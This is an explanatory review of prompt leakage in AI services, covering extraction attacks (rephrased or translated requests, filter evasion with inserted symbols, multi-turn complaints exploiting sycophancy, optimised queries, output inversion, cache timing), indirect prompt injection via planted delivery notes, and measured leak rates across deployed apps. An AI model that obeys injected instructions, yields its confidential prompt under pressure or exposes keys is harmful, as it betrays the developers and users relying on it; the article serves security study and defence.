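# Prompt leakage as a security risk: what exposed prompts reveal and which attacks they enable

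## What are system prompts and tuned prompts, and what does an attacker lack without them?

Prompt leakage is the disclosure of the hidden instructions that adapt a general AI model to a particular service. Most companies that offer a chatbot or a travel planner use an existing large language model (a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text piece by piece) rather than train their own. They put instructions, called the system prompt, in front of whatever the user types. The system prompt sets the model's role, its rules and the software tools it may use, and users normally never see it. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, compare the system prompt to the program logic of ordinary software and the model to the general-purpose engine that runs it.

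One reason to steal a prompt is to copy the service that uses it. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) argues that many products run on a model anybody can rent or download, so the prompt is the entire "secret sauce" and a person who has it can essentially replicate the service. This holds for a service that is little more than a prompt, but less so for one that also depends on a company's private database, which the prompt doesn't contain. An attacker who plans to make a service misbehave would also want the prompt, to learn what rules the service runs under.

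### The parts of a hosted service

Zhang and colleagues describe a service in its barest form as LM(p, q), a language model that receives a secret prompt p and a user's query q. Real services usually do something to the model's text before the user sees it, so a fuller version is

y = f(M(p, x))

Here M is the base model, meaning the trained model without any prompt, and p is the hidden prompt. The input x is everything that arrives from outside, including the user's message and any document or web page the service fetches. The function f is the post-processing, such as a filter that withholds suspicious replies or code that turns the model's text into a database command. If a service has no post-processing, f passes the text through unchanged. The output y is what the user receives. In most services, the software samples each next word from a set of probabilities, so the same p and x can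 give a different y on a second try.

In a hypothetical wholesaler's warehouse, staff type questions to a stock assistant in a chat window. The system prompt, about a page long, gives the assistant three tools: `check_stock` returns the number of units on the shelf, `read_delivery_note` opens a supplier's paperwork, and `place_order` sends an order. Under the prompt's reorder rule, the assistant orders 200 more units of an item from the usual supplier when fewer than 40 remain, and it needs a manager's approval only if the order costs more than $5,000. The last line marks the instructions as confidential.

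Suppose somebody asks how many boxes of gloves are left. The software puts p in front of the question and runs M, which writes a request to use `check_stock`. The software looks up the number, appends it to x, and runs M again. M then writes a sentence containing the answer. The post-processing f strips out the tool request and blocks any reply that repeats a full line of the prompt, and the user reads that there are 62 boxes. The formula therefore describes one pass through the model. A service with tools may make many passes per question, and x grows each time.

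The formula separates the prompt p from the user's input x, but the model receives both as one sequence of text. For older models such as GPT-3, the two were simply joined together. Later chat models use special markers around the system prompt, which in principle let the model distinguish the developer's text from the user's.

### Written prompts and tuned prompts

The stock assistant has a written prompt, which someone at the company typed in ordinary language. Raising the reorder threshold from 40 to 60 means changing one digit. A tuned prompt is produced by optimisation instead, though it can still consist of words. For example, *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks, cites AutoPrompt, a method that uses gradients to generate good prompts. A tuned prompt made of vectors (lists of numbers) is also called a soft prompt.

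Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token in a table that holds d numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. A written prompt of 300 tokens therefore reaches the model as 300 rows of d numbers. A soft prompt skips this lookup. It is a table s with L rows and d columns (Yang and colleagues write s ∈ ℝ^(L×d)), where L is the number of "virtual tokens", and the software places its rows directly before the rows for the user's text. These rows don't have to match any in the vocabulary table, so a soft prompt generally can't be read as text. With L = 20 and d = 4,096, the whole prompt is 81,920 numbers, while the model may have billions of weights.

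Finding the numbers takes examples, that is, inputs x₁, x₂, … with the wanted outputs t₁, t₂, …. For the stock assistant these could be a few thousand past questions from warehouse staff, each with the correct tool request. Training then searches for

s* = argminₛ Σᵢ ℓ(M(s, xᵢ), tᵢ)

where M(s, xᵢ) stands for the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs. The loss ℓ is a number that gets larger as the wanted output gets less probable; the usual choice is the negative logarithm of its probability. Each round of training runs some examples through the model with the current s in front, computes the loss, works out how the loss would change if each of the L × d numbers moved slightly, and moves them all a little in the direction that lowers it. The model's weights take part in the calculation but stay exactly where they are. Only s changes.

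Why go to this trouble when typing is free? Google Research's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* points to performance. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and a text prompt, scored 5 points lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, than a T5 model 800 times smaller whose weights had been through training for the task. Tuning a prompt is a way to recover some of that loss while one unchanged copy of the model serves every task. (Both models are now very old, and the gap need not be anything like as large for current ones, which follow written instructions far better.)

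Tuning a soft prompt s requires the model's weights, which are needed to calculate how the loss changes with s. Whoever tunes one therefore either hosts the model or uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Because the training examples shape every number in s, an attacker who steals it might learn private information about those examples, even though nobody can read the numbers as text.

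### What an outsider knows before a leak

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes three levels of knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs. A temporary worker with a login to the stock assistant, for example, can only type questions and read replies. Zhang and colleagues assume such an attacker can make roughly 100 queries, each in a fresh conversation, while Yang and colleagues set no limit.

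Grey-box access adds some internal signal, such as probabilities or losses. The worker would have it if the assistant's API returned the probability the model had given each word of a reply. NIST defines the category more broadly to include, for instance, an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

White-box access means knowing the whole system, including the weights and the prompt. The company's engineer has this access and can calculate how changing one word of x would shift the probability of any reply. NIST's definition also requires knowledge of the training data, which this calculation doesn't need.

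If the company built its assistant on an open-weight model M and says so on its website, an outsider can download M and run it with any prompt they like. They still can't compute M(p, x) for the real service, because they don't have its prompt, p.

| Part | In the stock assistant | What an outsider has before any leak |
|---|---|---|
| M | An open-weight model | All the weights if the company names the model, otherwise a guess |
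| p | Three tools, the reorder rule, the confidentiality line | Hints from behaviour |
| x | Staff questions, tool results, delivery notes | Their own messages, and any delivery note they wrote themselves |
| f | Removes tool requests, blocks copied lines | Its visible effects, such as a reply that never appears |
| y | The finished reply | Everything in their own conversations |

Zhang and colleagues built 60 test services on six different models and correctly identified M, the model behind each service, 71.7% of the time by checking which candidate's replies most resembled the service's. They ran each candidate with a prompt they had already extracted, so an attacker without one would have a harder time identifying M.

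A system's behaviour can reveal quite a lot about its prompt. A worker who watches the shelves for a month may well notice that new stock gets ordered at around 40 units. It is much harder to discover from the chat window that the ordering tool is called `place_order`, what information it expects, or that a $4,900 order goes out without human review. The exact wording of the prompt is harder still to discover, and an attack optimised against one wording may not work against another.

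### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. In the warehouse, a worker might type a message that gets the assistant to order 5,000 units of an item that is already well stocked. The attack is indirect when the instructions arrive in material that the model reads. A supplier could hide them in a delivery note, and an honest employee would trigger the order by asking for a summary. The supplier doesn't need a login, only control over a document that ends up in x. NIST attributes many such weaknesses to language models' lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

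A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output that its safety training or rules forbid. For example, a user jailbreaks the stock assistant by getting it to explain how to make a toxic gas from the cleaning products on the shelves.

The two overlap, and the literature divides them differently. NIST allows for an attacker using prompt injection to deliver a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt. Xia and colleagues sort threats by the part of the input concerned, with leakage as the main threat to system prompts and jailbreaks as the main threat to user prompts. The warehouse examples suggest a rougher distinction for judging how useful a leak is to an attacker. The unwanted order misuses a tool and a rule that p describes, so p should help the attacker. The refusal to explain toxic gas probably comes from M's training, and the stock assistant's prompt may not mention it.

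### Where the problem came from

Prompt injection and prompt leakage came to light together in 2022. The company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, on 3 May. Riley Goodside posted examples publicly in September, and the next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He based it on SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs the text as part of the command. A good remedy for SQL injection is to send the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture that current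 models use.

He also showed that the same trick could make GPT-3 print its prompt. Within days, a user got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to post its own instructions. The bot replied to any mention of remote work, and its instructions were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the first systematic measurements in November, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model print a chosen text, from prompt leaking, where the attacker makes it print its prompt, and tested both on GPT-3 with 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Goal hijacking succeeded in 58.6% of attempts in their main setting. Prompt leaking was harder and depended heavily on phrasing. A plain request to print the prompt worked 2.9% of the time (one prompt in 35), while one posing as a spell-checking job worked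 23.6% of the time. These were short sample prompts that nobody was trying to protect, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial services.

Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, made the problem widely known in February 2023. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, obtained its instructions the day after Microsoft unveiled it. The instructions gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and forbade it to disclose that name. Willison (2023) quoted another line, which covered requests to see the rules: Sydney "declines it as they are confidential and permanent".

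A model can also make up a plausible prompt, so Liu's text alone proved little. The next day another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list by a different method, posing as an OpenAI developer. Microsoft later confirmed that the list was genuine. By that Friday Liu's original request had stopped working, but he got the prompt again with another approach.

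## How do hidden prompts get out?

The simplest way to obtain a hidden prompt is to ask for it. The stock assistant's system prompt comes at the start of the text its model reads, and the model can easily copy it out. The model's training and the line marking the instructions as confidential may make a refusal more likely, but neither guarantees one. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the request has a fair chance of finding a wording that works.

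### Direct and disguised requests

Zhang and colleagues measured how well simply asking for a hidden prompt works. They wrote five requests by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, and tested them on services built on 11 models, whose prompts they already knew. To save money, they used only the 15 best requests on the GPT-4 services. A full attack on one GPT-4 prompt cost less than a dollar.

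Their stricter measure, exact match, requires every sentence of the prompt p to appear word for word in the attacker's guess g. Approximate match requires only that

|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

where |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt, and LCS(p, g) is the longest series of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. A guess that contains 270 tokens of a 300-token prompt in the right order therefore passes.

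By the approximate measure, the requests recovered 86.0% of prompts from GPT-4 and 95.2% from Meta's largest open-weight Llama-2 chat model. Even Alpaca-7B, the least vulnerable of the 11 models, leaked 67.9%. Exact recovery was less common, at 63.3% for GPT-4. The markers around the system prompt in GPT-4 and Llama-2 evidently didn't prevent the copying, but these services had no confidentiality instruction and no filter.

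Commercial chatbots did have such protections, so attackers had to find ways around them. Bing Chat refused an English request for its prompt but complied with the same request in Japanese. Zhang and colleagues think a filter was checking replies for passages copied from the prompt, which a Japanese translation would not contain. The attacker can then translate the reply back into English. The stock assistant's filter for copied lines would have the same weakness.

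They also tried a stricter filter on their own services. It returned an empty reply whenever the model's text shared five consecutive words with the prompt, and it cut the success of plain requests to zero on three models, including GPT-4. To get around it, they asked models to put a symbol between every two words or to encrypt the text with a simple cipher. The largest Llama-2 model still leaked 68% to 80% of prompts, depending on the collection. Alpaca-7B leaked almost none, apparently because it couldn't follow the formatting instructions. None of the three models in this test could apply the cipher properly, so nearly all the successes came from the symbols. A current model could presumably follow both kinds of instruction.

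These percentages are out of date because the models are from 2023 and early 2024. The 2026 work by Yang, Zeng and colleagues on real applications is a better guide to services running now.

### How does an attacker know the text is genuine?

Zhang and colleagues check whether extracted texts agree, as the two students' copies of Bing Chat's rules did, to tell a real prompt from an invented one without seeing the original. If many differently worded requests produce the same text, the model is probably copying it from its prompt. If the stock assistant gives the reorder threshold as 40 in one reply, 25 in the next and 100 in a third, it is probably making the number up.

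They turned this into a score. From practice prompts they collected 16,000 extractions, and on these they trained a small language model to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contains, given what the other requests had produced. For an extraction eᵢ the score is

P(eᵢ) = average over π of R(eᵢ | π(other extractions))

where R is the trained model's estimate and π is a random ordering of the other extractions. Averaging over orderings stops the result from depending on which extraction happens to come first. The attacker keeps the extraction with the highest P and trusts it if P is at least 90%. At that threshold the chosen text was genuine more than 90% of the time, or about 80% for Alpaca-7B.

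For the commercial chatbots, the researchers instead compared prompts extracted in different languages. Those from Claude 3 Sonnet matched each other, but they lacked three sentences of the prompt that an Anthropic employee had published and included one extra sentence. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the nine days between the two versions.

If separate extractions return the same text, that is good evidence that the model didn't invent it at random. It is much weaker evidence that the text is not a decoy, because a developer can plant a false prompt for the model to repeat, and every extraction may then return it.

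### Pressing over several turns

A model that at first refuses to reveal its prompt may still reveal it when asked again. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*. They built a question-answering assistant for news, finance, law and medicine, whose prompt contained its instructions and two short documents that the software had looked up for each question. The attacker first asked an ordinary question and added a request to print the text above. In a second message, the attacker complained that the model had forgotten to do so and repeated the request.

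Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second. The rate for GPT-4 rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. Google's Gemini model had the smallest increase, from 28.7% to 43.2%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to change a correct answer when a user objects to it. Their smaller comparison suggests that repeating the request also matters. Attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time when the second message only repeated the request, and 86.5% when it also included a complaint. A complaint with no earlier request succeeded 21% of the time.

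An attack counted as successful even if it leaked only the looked-up documents. But the proprietary models also leaked their instructions, in about 10% of first replies and 79% of second replies. The scoring software reported too many leaks at the first turn. In a hand-labelled sample, only 64% of its first-turn reports were correct, compared with 96% at the second turn. The real increase between turns may therefore have been larger than the published one.

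These runs had no defences, and combining all the paper's black-box defences lowered the rate for proprietary models to 5.3%. The models are now several generations old, so neither figure should be applied to a current service. Anyone testing a current service should still ask for the prompt more than once.

### Queries optimised on a surrogate model

*PLEAK* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for queries that leak hidden prompts, instead of relying on someone's ingenuity to write them by hand. Because the attacker can't run calculations inside the target service, the search uses a surrogate model, with stand-in prompts in place of the hidden one. A query that makes the surrogate repeat many different stand-ins may also make the target repeat its hidden prompt.

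Let r be a stand-in prompt of nᵣ tokens and q the query. The attacker looks for the q with the lowest loss

L(q) = −Σᵣ (1/nᵣ) Σᵢ log Pr(rᵢ | r, q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here Pr is the probability that the surrogate, given r followed by q and the part of r it has already copied, writes the next token of r. The loss is low when the surrogate is likely to copy every stand-in from start to finish. The search goes as follows:

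1. The attacker collects the stand-ins (16 in these experiments) and starts with a query of 8 to 16 random tokens.
2. For each position in the query, the software calculates how the loss would change if the token's vector moved slightly. A soft prompt could simply move that way, but a query has to consist of real tokens. The software therefore uses the calculation to shortlist replacement tokens.
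3. It runs the surrogate with each shortlisted token, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats until no replacement helps.
4. At first the loss covers only the opening 30 or 50 tokens of each stand-in. The software then extends it by the same amount, again and again, until it covers whole prompts. This makes the search easier, and it suits the way models write: once the surrogate has copied the opening, it tends to carry on.
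5. The attacker sends several finished queries to the real service, compares each pair of replies, and keeps the longest text that two of them share.

The last step resembles Zhang and colleagues' agreement test but uses a simple comparison instead of a trained model. Making one query took about two hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

Hui and colleagues tried four such queries on 50 applications on Poe, a platform where people publish their own chatbots. They used Llama-2 as the surrogate and didn't know which models the applications ran on. PLEAK recovered 68% of the system prompts exactly, while handwritten requests from earlier papers managed 20%. (The 50 applications all had public prompts, so that the researchers could check the results. On Poe as a whole, 55% of developers' applications kept theirs confidential.)

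Part of that lead may come from how success was measured. Hui and colleagues' exact match allows no text besides the prompt, and models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here are". In one of their laboratory tests, with Llama-2 as the target and role-playing prompts, Zhang and colleagues' requests drew out the complete prompt 48.0% of the time, but the prompt and nothing else only 0.4% of the time. PLEAK removes most such extra text by comparing replies. It still did much better when extra text was allowed, drawing out the complete prompt 99.2% of the time, so optimisation clearly contributed to the lead.

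An attacker with access to the target model's weights can search for an attack string on the model itself, without a surrogate. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) optimised strings on the smallest Llama-2 chat model, which they had instructed never to share its instructions. One string made the model reproduce, on average, 90.4% of the text of system prompts not used in the search. The share of prompts recovered in full could be quite different.

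The strings look like gibberish to a person, and some contain no letters. Geiping and colleagues noticed that programming terms, words connected with position or repetition, and unclosed brackets recur in the successful strings. They suggest that the brackets obscure where the user's text ends and the model's begins, so the model continues the text as if it were still part of the input. They didn't test this by removing only the brackets.

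Methods for optimising queries have developed since 2024. *OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 method by Nie and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The reward depends on how closely the extracted words match the real prompt.

### Why do models repeat their prompts?

The model has to copy a long text accurately, whether the query is a polite request or a string of brackets. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers two hypotheses about how this happens.

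According to their "convincing premise" hypothesis, models copy familiar text more readily. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which for a prompt of n tokens is

PPL(p) = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log Pr(pᵢ | p₁ … pᵢ₋₁))

A prompt has low perplexity when the model can easily predict each next token. In tests on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, low-perplexity prompts tended to leak more often, and those with a perplexity above about 50 leaked relatively little. However, many low-perplexity prompts did not leak on Phi-1.5B, so low perplexity alone is not enough to make a prompt leak.

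Other results in the same paper count against the hypothesis. Descriptions of software tools, which are full of web addresses and odd identifiers, leaked in full more often than ordinary instructions of similar length. The stock assistant may therefore be more exposed, since its prompt describes three tools. When Liang and colleagues had prompts rephrased to make them less familiar, average perplexity rose from 38 to 52, but the share of prompts that Llama-2 leaked completely also rose, from 37% to 59%. They suggest that the new versions were still familiar because a model had written them, but by perplexity, their own measure of familiarity, the new versions were less familiar. Inserting strange tokens at random did cut complete leaks to 14%, though short fragments leaked slightly more than before.

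The "parallel translation" hypothesis concerns attention. Each time a model writes a token, components called attention heads give weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much each one influences the result. A model with 7 billion parameters has about a thousand heads. Liang and colleagues propose that some of them link each token of the prompt directly to its copy in the reply. To find them, they calculated for every head

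α = (Πₜ Attn(pₜ, p′ₜ))^(1/n)

where Attn(pₜ, p′ₜ) is the weight connecting the prompt's token number t with its counterpart in the reply. The formula gives the geometric mean of those weights, which is high only if the link holds along the whole text. In three successful extractions, 8 to 10 heads had unusually high values. They were largely the same heads for different prompts, which points to a general copying mechanism that the model acquired in training.

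No such heads appeared in three failed extractions. But six cases are very few, and the comparison is partly circular because a failed extraction contains no copy of the prompt for any head to align with. A better test, which Liang and colleagues propose as future work, would be to disable those 8 to 10 heads and check whether the model could still repeat its prompt.

Some support comes from defences designed to break the links. Adding a fake prompt cut complete leaks from 37% to 9%, and adding a repeated meaningless prefix cut them to 6%. The attention maps showed the model copying the fake prompt or the prefix instead. This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the model was still copying and copied the added text first.

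I would treat the attention account as the more promising of the two.

Both are based on small models from 2023, and prompt length also matters. Llama-2-7B seldom leaked long prompts in full, but with prompts of around 660 tokens it nearly always leaked at least 12 consecutive tokens.

### Rebuilding a prompt from ordinary outputs

The attacks described so far aim at verbatim recovery, which means getting the prompt's exact words. But a service's answers depend on its prompt, so they reveal information about it even if the model never repeats a line. An attacker who works backwards from the answers usually achieves functional recovery, which means getting a different text that makes a model behave much as the original does.

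The two need different measures. For functional recovery, Liang and colleagues run the original prompt p and the recovered prompt p′ on the same test questions and require

|average score with p − average score with p′| ≤ δ

where δ is the difference they are willing to tolerate. Other researchers compare the outputs directly. A cheaper and less direct method is to convert both prompts into vectors that represent their meaning and calculate the cosine similarity, which is highest when the vectors point the same way.

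Suppose an attacker recovers a 300-token version of the stock assistant's prompt that is correct except for the reorder threshold, which reads 60 instead of 40.

| Measure | Kind of recovery | Result for this guess |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Verbatim | Fails, because one sentence differs |
| Approximate match | Verbatim | Passes, with 299 of 300 tokens |
| Cosine similarity of the prompts | Functional, indirectly | Close to the maximum |
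| Similarity of outputs | Functional | High, except when 40 to 59 units remain |
| Difference in task score | Functional | Passes if few test questions involve 40 to 59 units |

A competitor who wants to copy the assistant could tolerate this error, but someone planning a fraudulent order just under the $5,000 approval limit needs the correct figure.

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes output2prompt, a method for reconstructing hidden prompts using only harmless requests. Four requests, such as one for 16 questions a user might ask the service, produce 64 short outputs. A separate model, trained on many known pairs of outputs and prompts, then writes the prompt that probably produced those outputs. Each output reflects a slightly different part of the prompt, so more outputs help, up to about 64. A filter for suspicious requests wouldn't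 catch this attack because the requests are ordinary.

In their main test, the researchers recovered short user prompts from Llama-2 Chat. The recovered prompts had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 96.7 out of 100, but only 21.1% were identical to them. Adversarial requests that recovered no prompt exactly still averaged 85.8, so the similarity score is less impressive than it looks.

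An attacker may not even need access to the service. Online marketplaces sell prompts and advertise them with a sample input and output. *PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build a working substitute from as little as one such pair. The researchers first practise on public prompts of the same category, such as those for writing advertisements. A language model guesses each public prompt from its output, and the software records how the guess's results differ from the original's in style, logic and sentence structure. These differences then guide the guess at the target prompt. The software then masks words specific to the sample input, because a prompt that mentions running shoes would not work well for advertising umbrellas.

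PRSA reached a success rate of up to 48% with a single query against applications in OpenAI's GPT Store that had instructions not to disclose their prompts, compared with 8% for prompt injection. The comparison favours PRSA somewhat, because PRSA only has to produce a prompt that works similarly, which is easier than recovering the original text.

The newest of these methods aims to recover wording closer to the original. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write backwards. They generate passages by having the target model continue from every token in its vocabulary. They then reverse these passages and train the backwards model to predict what comes next in the reversed text, which is what came before in the original. After further training on 400 real prompts and their responses, the model can be given a single reversed response, which it continues until it has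 produced a prompt.

On 100 test prompts for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, PTP scored 64.8 for exact match, against 25.4 for the best version of output2prompt. Its cosine similarity was slightly lower, at 86.1 against 89.4. The exact-match figures need caution because, for both methods, they are higher than the paper's average scores for token F1, a measure of shared tokens. A perfectly recovered prompt gets the maximum F1 score, so the average F1 shouldn't be lower than the share of exact matches. PTP probably does recover wording better, but 64.8 may not be the percentage of prompts it recovered word for word.

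There are other reasons not to expect a single reply to reveal the stock assistant's prompt. The test prompts were user requests of about 25 to 30 tokens, and the exact-match score fell to 17 on responses from Llama-2. A page of hidden rules is much harder to recover, especially since a reply about gloves contains no trace of the approval limit.

### Timing leaks from shared caches

Some leaks come from the system that serves the model. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. Many providers store these results in a cache. When a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored results and the reply starts sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can tell from the faster reply that someone else has sent a text with the same beginning.

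The attacker exploits this one token at a time. Once they know that a text begins "Patient presents", they send requests that continue it with different guesses, and the guess that matches the cache gets a faster reply. Wang and colleagues used a variant based on the order of replies. Their test server ran SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, which can prioritize the waiting request with the longest cached beginning. They placed 20 guesses between two groups of 20 dummy requests, and a correct guess got a reply before the other guesses.

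The effort an attack takes depends on how quickly the attacker guesses right. OptiLeak therefore trains a local model on text from the victim's field, such as medicine, then finds words that occur even though the model assigns them a low probability. In one example, "skin" ranked only 478th among the possible continuations of "Patient presents". Further training teaches the model to rank such words above its wrong predictions.

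On a set of financial questions, the attack's average fell from 241 requests per token to 19, a factor of 12.48. Ordinary training on financial text had already brought it down to 21, so the special treatment of difficult words added little there. On one set of medical questions, the total reduction was only from 42 to 22. With training on the wrong field, the attack needed more requests than with no training at all.

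Wang and colleagues recovered other customers' questions in these experiments but didn't test system prompts. In principle, an attacker could recover a system prompt at the start of a cached request in the same way, if they can send text that begins at the same point. At 19 requests per token, a 300-token prompt would take about 5,800 requests. A separate cache for each user prevents the attack, but the server then has to repeat work that customers could have shared. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI and DeepSeek already isolate their users' caches.

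### Ordinary software faults

Sometimes the software itself sends the prompt to the user. Open WebUI is a program that organisations install to run their own chat service. When an ordinary user logged in, the browser requested a list of available models, and the server's response included the system prompts an administrator had written for those models. Version 0.8.9 fixed the fault, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45351 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database from 15 May 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the fault's severity at 6.5 out of 10.

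The attacker needs an account but no skill with language models. They receive the prompt exactly as the administrator typed it, so they don't need to test whether it is genuine. Refusal training and output filters don't prevent the leak, because the model never runs.

The program's permissions caused a related fault. To let a group use a model, an administrator had to give the group read permission, which also let its members fetch the system prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45387* (2026) dates the disclosure to 14 May, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2728* (2026) lists version 0.9.5 as the fix. The person who reported the fault suggested a separate permission for using a model without seeing its settings.

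## How many deployed services leak, and what do their prompts contain?

Most services that researchers have tested leak their prompts. In the broadest test, Yang and colleagues extracted system prompts from 1,064 (89%) of 1,200 public applications on six platforms. Every leaked prompt described how the application does its job, but very few contained passwords or similar secrets.

### 1,200 applications on six platforms

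Four of the platforms belong to the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and let developers add tools and multi-step workflows to a prompt. The other two are Poe and OpenAI's GPT Store, where an application is usually little more than a prompt on top of a model. Yang and colleagues chose 200 applications from each platform, covering a range of categories, functions and levels of popularity, so each platform counts equally in the 89%, however many people use it.

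The attack queries came from open collections kept by security communities. The researchers sent each query to an application ten times, because replies vary. If a developer had provided contact details, the researchers asked the developer whether the text was the real prompt. Otherwise, the suspected prompt had to appear with the same meaning in at least 7 of the 10 replies to the same query. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and the case counted as a leak only if both agreed.

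Leakage rates ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another, but the paper identifies the platforms only by letters.

About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had instructions against disclosure, like the last line of the stock assistant's prompt. Such instructions may have helped somewhat, since nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had them too. But even if all 136 did, about 553 of the 689 applications with such instructions still leaked, which is 80%.

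Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, reports a similar figure for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people adapt with their own instructions and publish in the GPT Store. Basic attacks worked on 77.5% of the custom GPTs with defences.

### What the consistency rule can miss

Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers, so they probably relied on the consistency rule, rather than a developer's confirmation, to identify most of the 1,064 leaks. The rule can produce both false positives and false negatives.

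Requiring a query to succeed in at least 7 of 10 attempts may miss some real leaks. A query that extracts the prompt half the time has only a 17% chance of meeting that threshold, yet an attacker who sends it ten times will almost certainly get the prompt at least once. The researchers tried a variety of queries, which makes such misses less likely, but some of the 136 applications might still leak to an attacker who keeps trying.

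Text that isn't the prompt may also pass. This rule compares replies to one request repeated ten times, rather than to differently worded requests as in Zhang and colleagues' agreement test. A model may well invent the same answer each time it gets the same request. For example, a model can make up plausible instructions about planning trips from a travel planner's name alone, and ten such replies could easily agree in meaning. The two reviewers had no original prompt to check the replies against. A decoy planted by the developer would pass in the same way.

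Agreement between replies also does not show that the text is complete. If a model always leaves out the last paragraph of its prompt, all ten replies will still match. Any secrets in that paragraph would be missing from the researchers' breakdown of prompt contents.

### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked prompts by type. The approximate numbers below follow from their percentages.

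| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic: the application's job and its rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | 9 |

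The first row matters most to somebody who wants to copy an application, and every leak included it. An attacker who wants to misuse an application's tools would look for workflow details, which were much rarer. The stock assistant, whose prompt describes three tools, would be unusual in this sample. This is a little surprising because four of the six platforms support tools. Perhaps many developers don't use them, or the platforms pass tool descriptions to the model separately from the text that developers write.

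The personal data included names, phone numbers and home addresses. The internal defence rules came mainly from one platform and were instructions to the underlying model for handling jailbreaks and prompt injection. An attacker who reads them learns what triggers a refusal and can look for requests that avoid those triggers. If the platform uses the same rules in all its applications, a leak from one could help an attacker against the others.

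Access secrets are the most serious category, because an attacker can use them immediately. For instance, the developer of a popular travel-planning application that used Amap, a Chinese map service, to work out routes had put its Amap API key into the system prompt. An API key is a string of characters that identifies the customer making a request, so anyone who extracted the prompt could send Amap requests in the developer's name and use up any usage the developer had paid for. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers, which shows that the key was real and not made up by the model, so this case doesn't depend on the consistency rule.

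Many of the developers who answered the researchers were surprised that users could obtain their prompts, and some removed personal information. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety problems don't fit well into its bug bounty programme, because they aren't individual faults that it can fix directly.

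### Custom GPTs in OpenAI's store

Both numbers need correcting in the often-repeated claim that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs leak their prompts. The claim comes from the abstract of *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025).

The 14,904 GPTs were a random sample from a catalogue of 349,000, after the researchers had removed those that no longer existed. They didn't send the leak query to all of them because OpenAI limited their two accounts to 100 messages every three hours, according to the conference version, *Unsafe by Design?* (2025). From the two largest groups, which held about 10,000 GPTs, they tested only 200 each: the 100 most popular, the 50 least popular and 50 at random. The group results add up to 4,318 leaks among 4,648 GPTs, or 92.9%. The body of the paper gives the same percentage, so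 the 92.2% in the abstract is probably an error.

The rate is plausible for the whole sample, since the two groups the researchers only partly tested had leak rates of 92.5% and 93.0%. Across all nine groups, the rate ranged from 88.5% for image-generation GPTs to 95.3% for programming ones. Less popular GPTs tended to leak more, but the most popular ones also leaked.

The researchers sent each GPT one leak query and scored the result as 1 or 0. With only one reply per GPT, they could not check for consistency, so some of the recorded leaks may be hallucinated. But an attacker who tried a second wording would presumably have extracted prompts from some of the GPTs that did not leak in response to the first.

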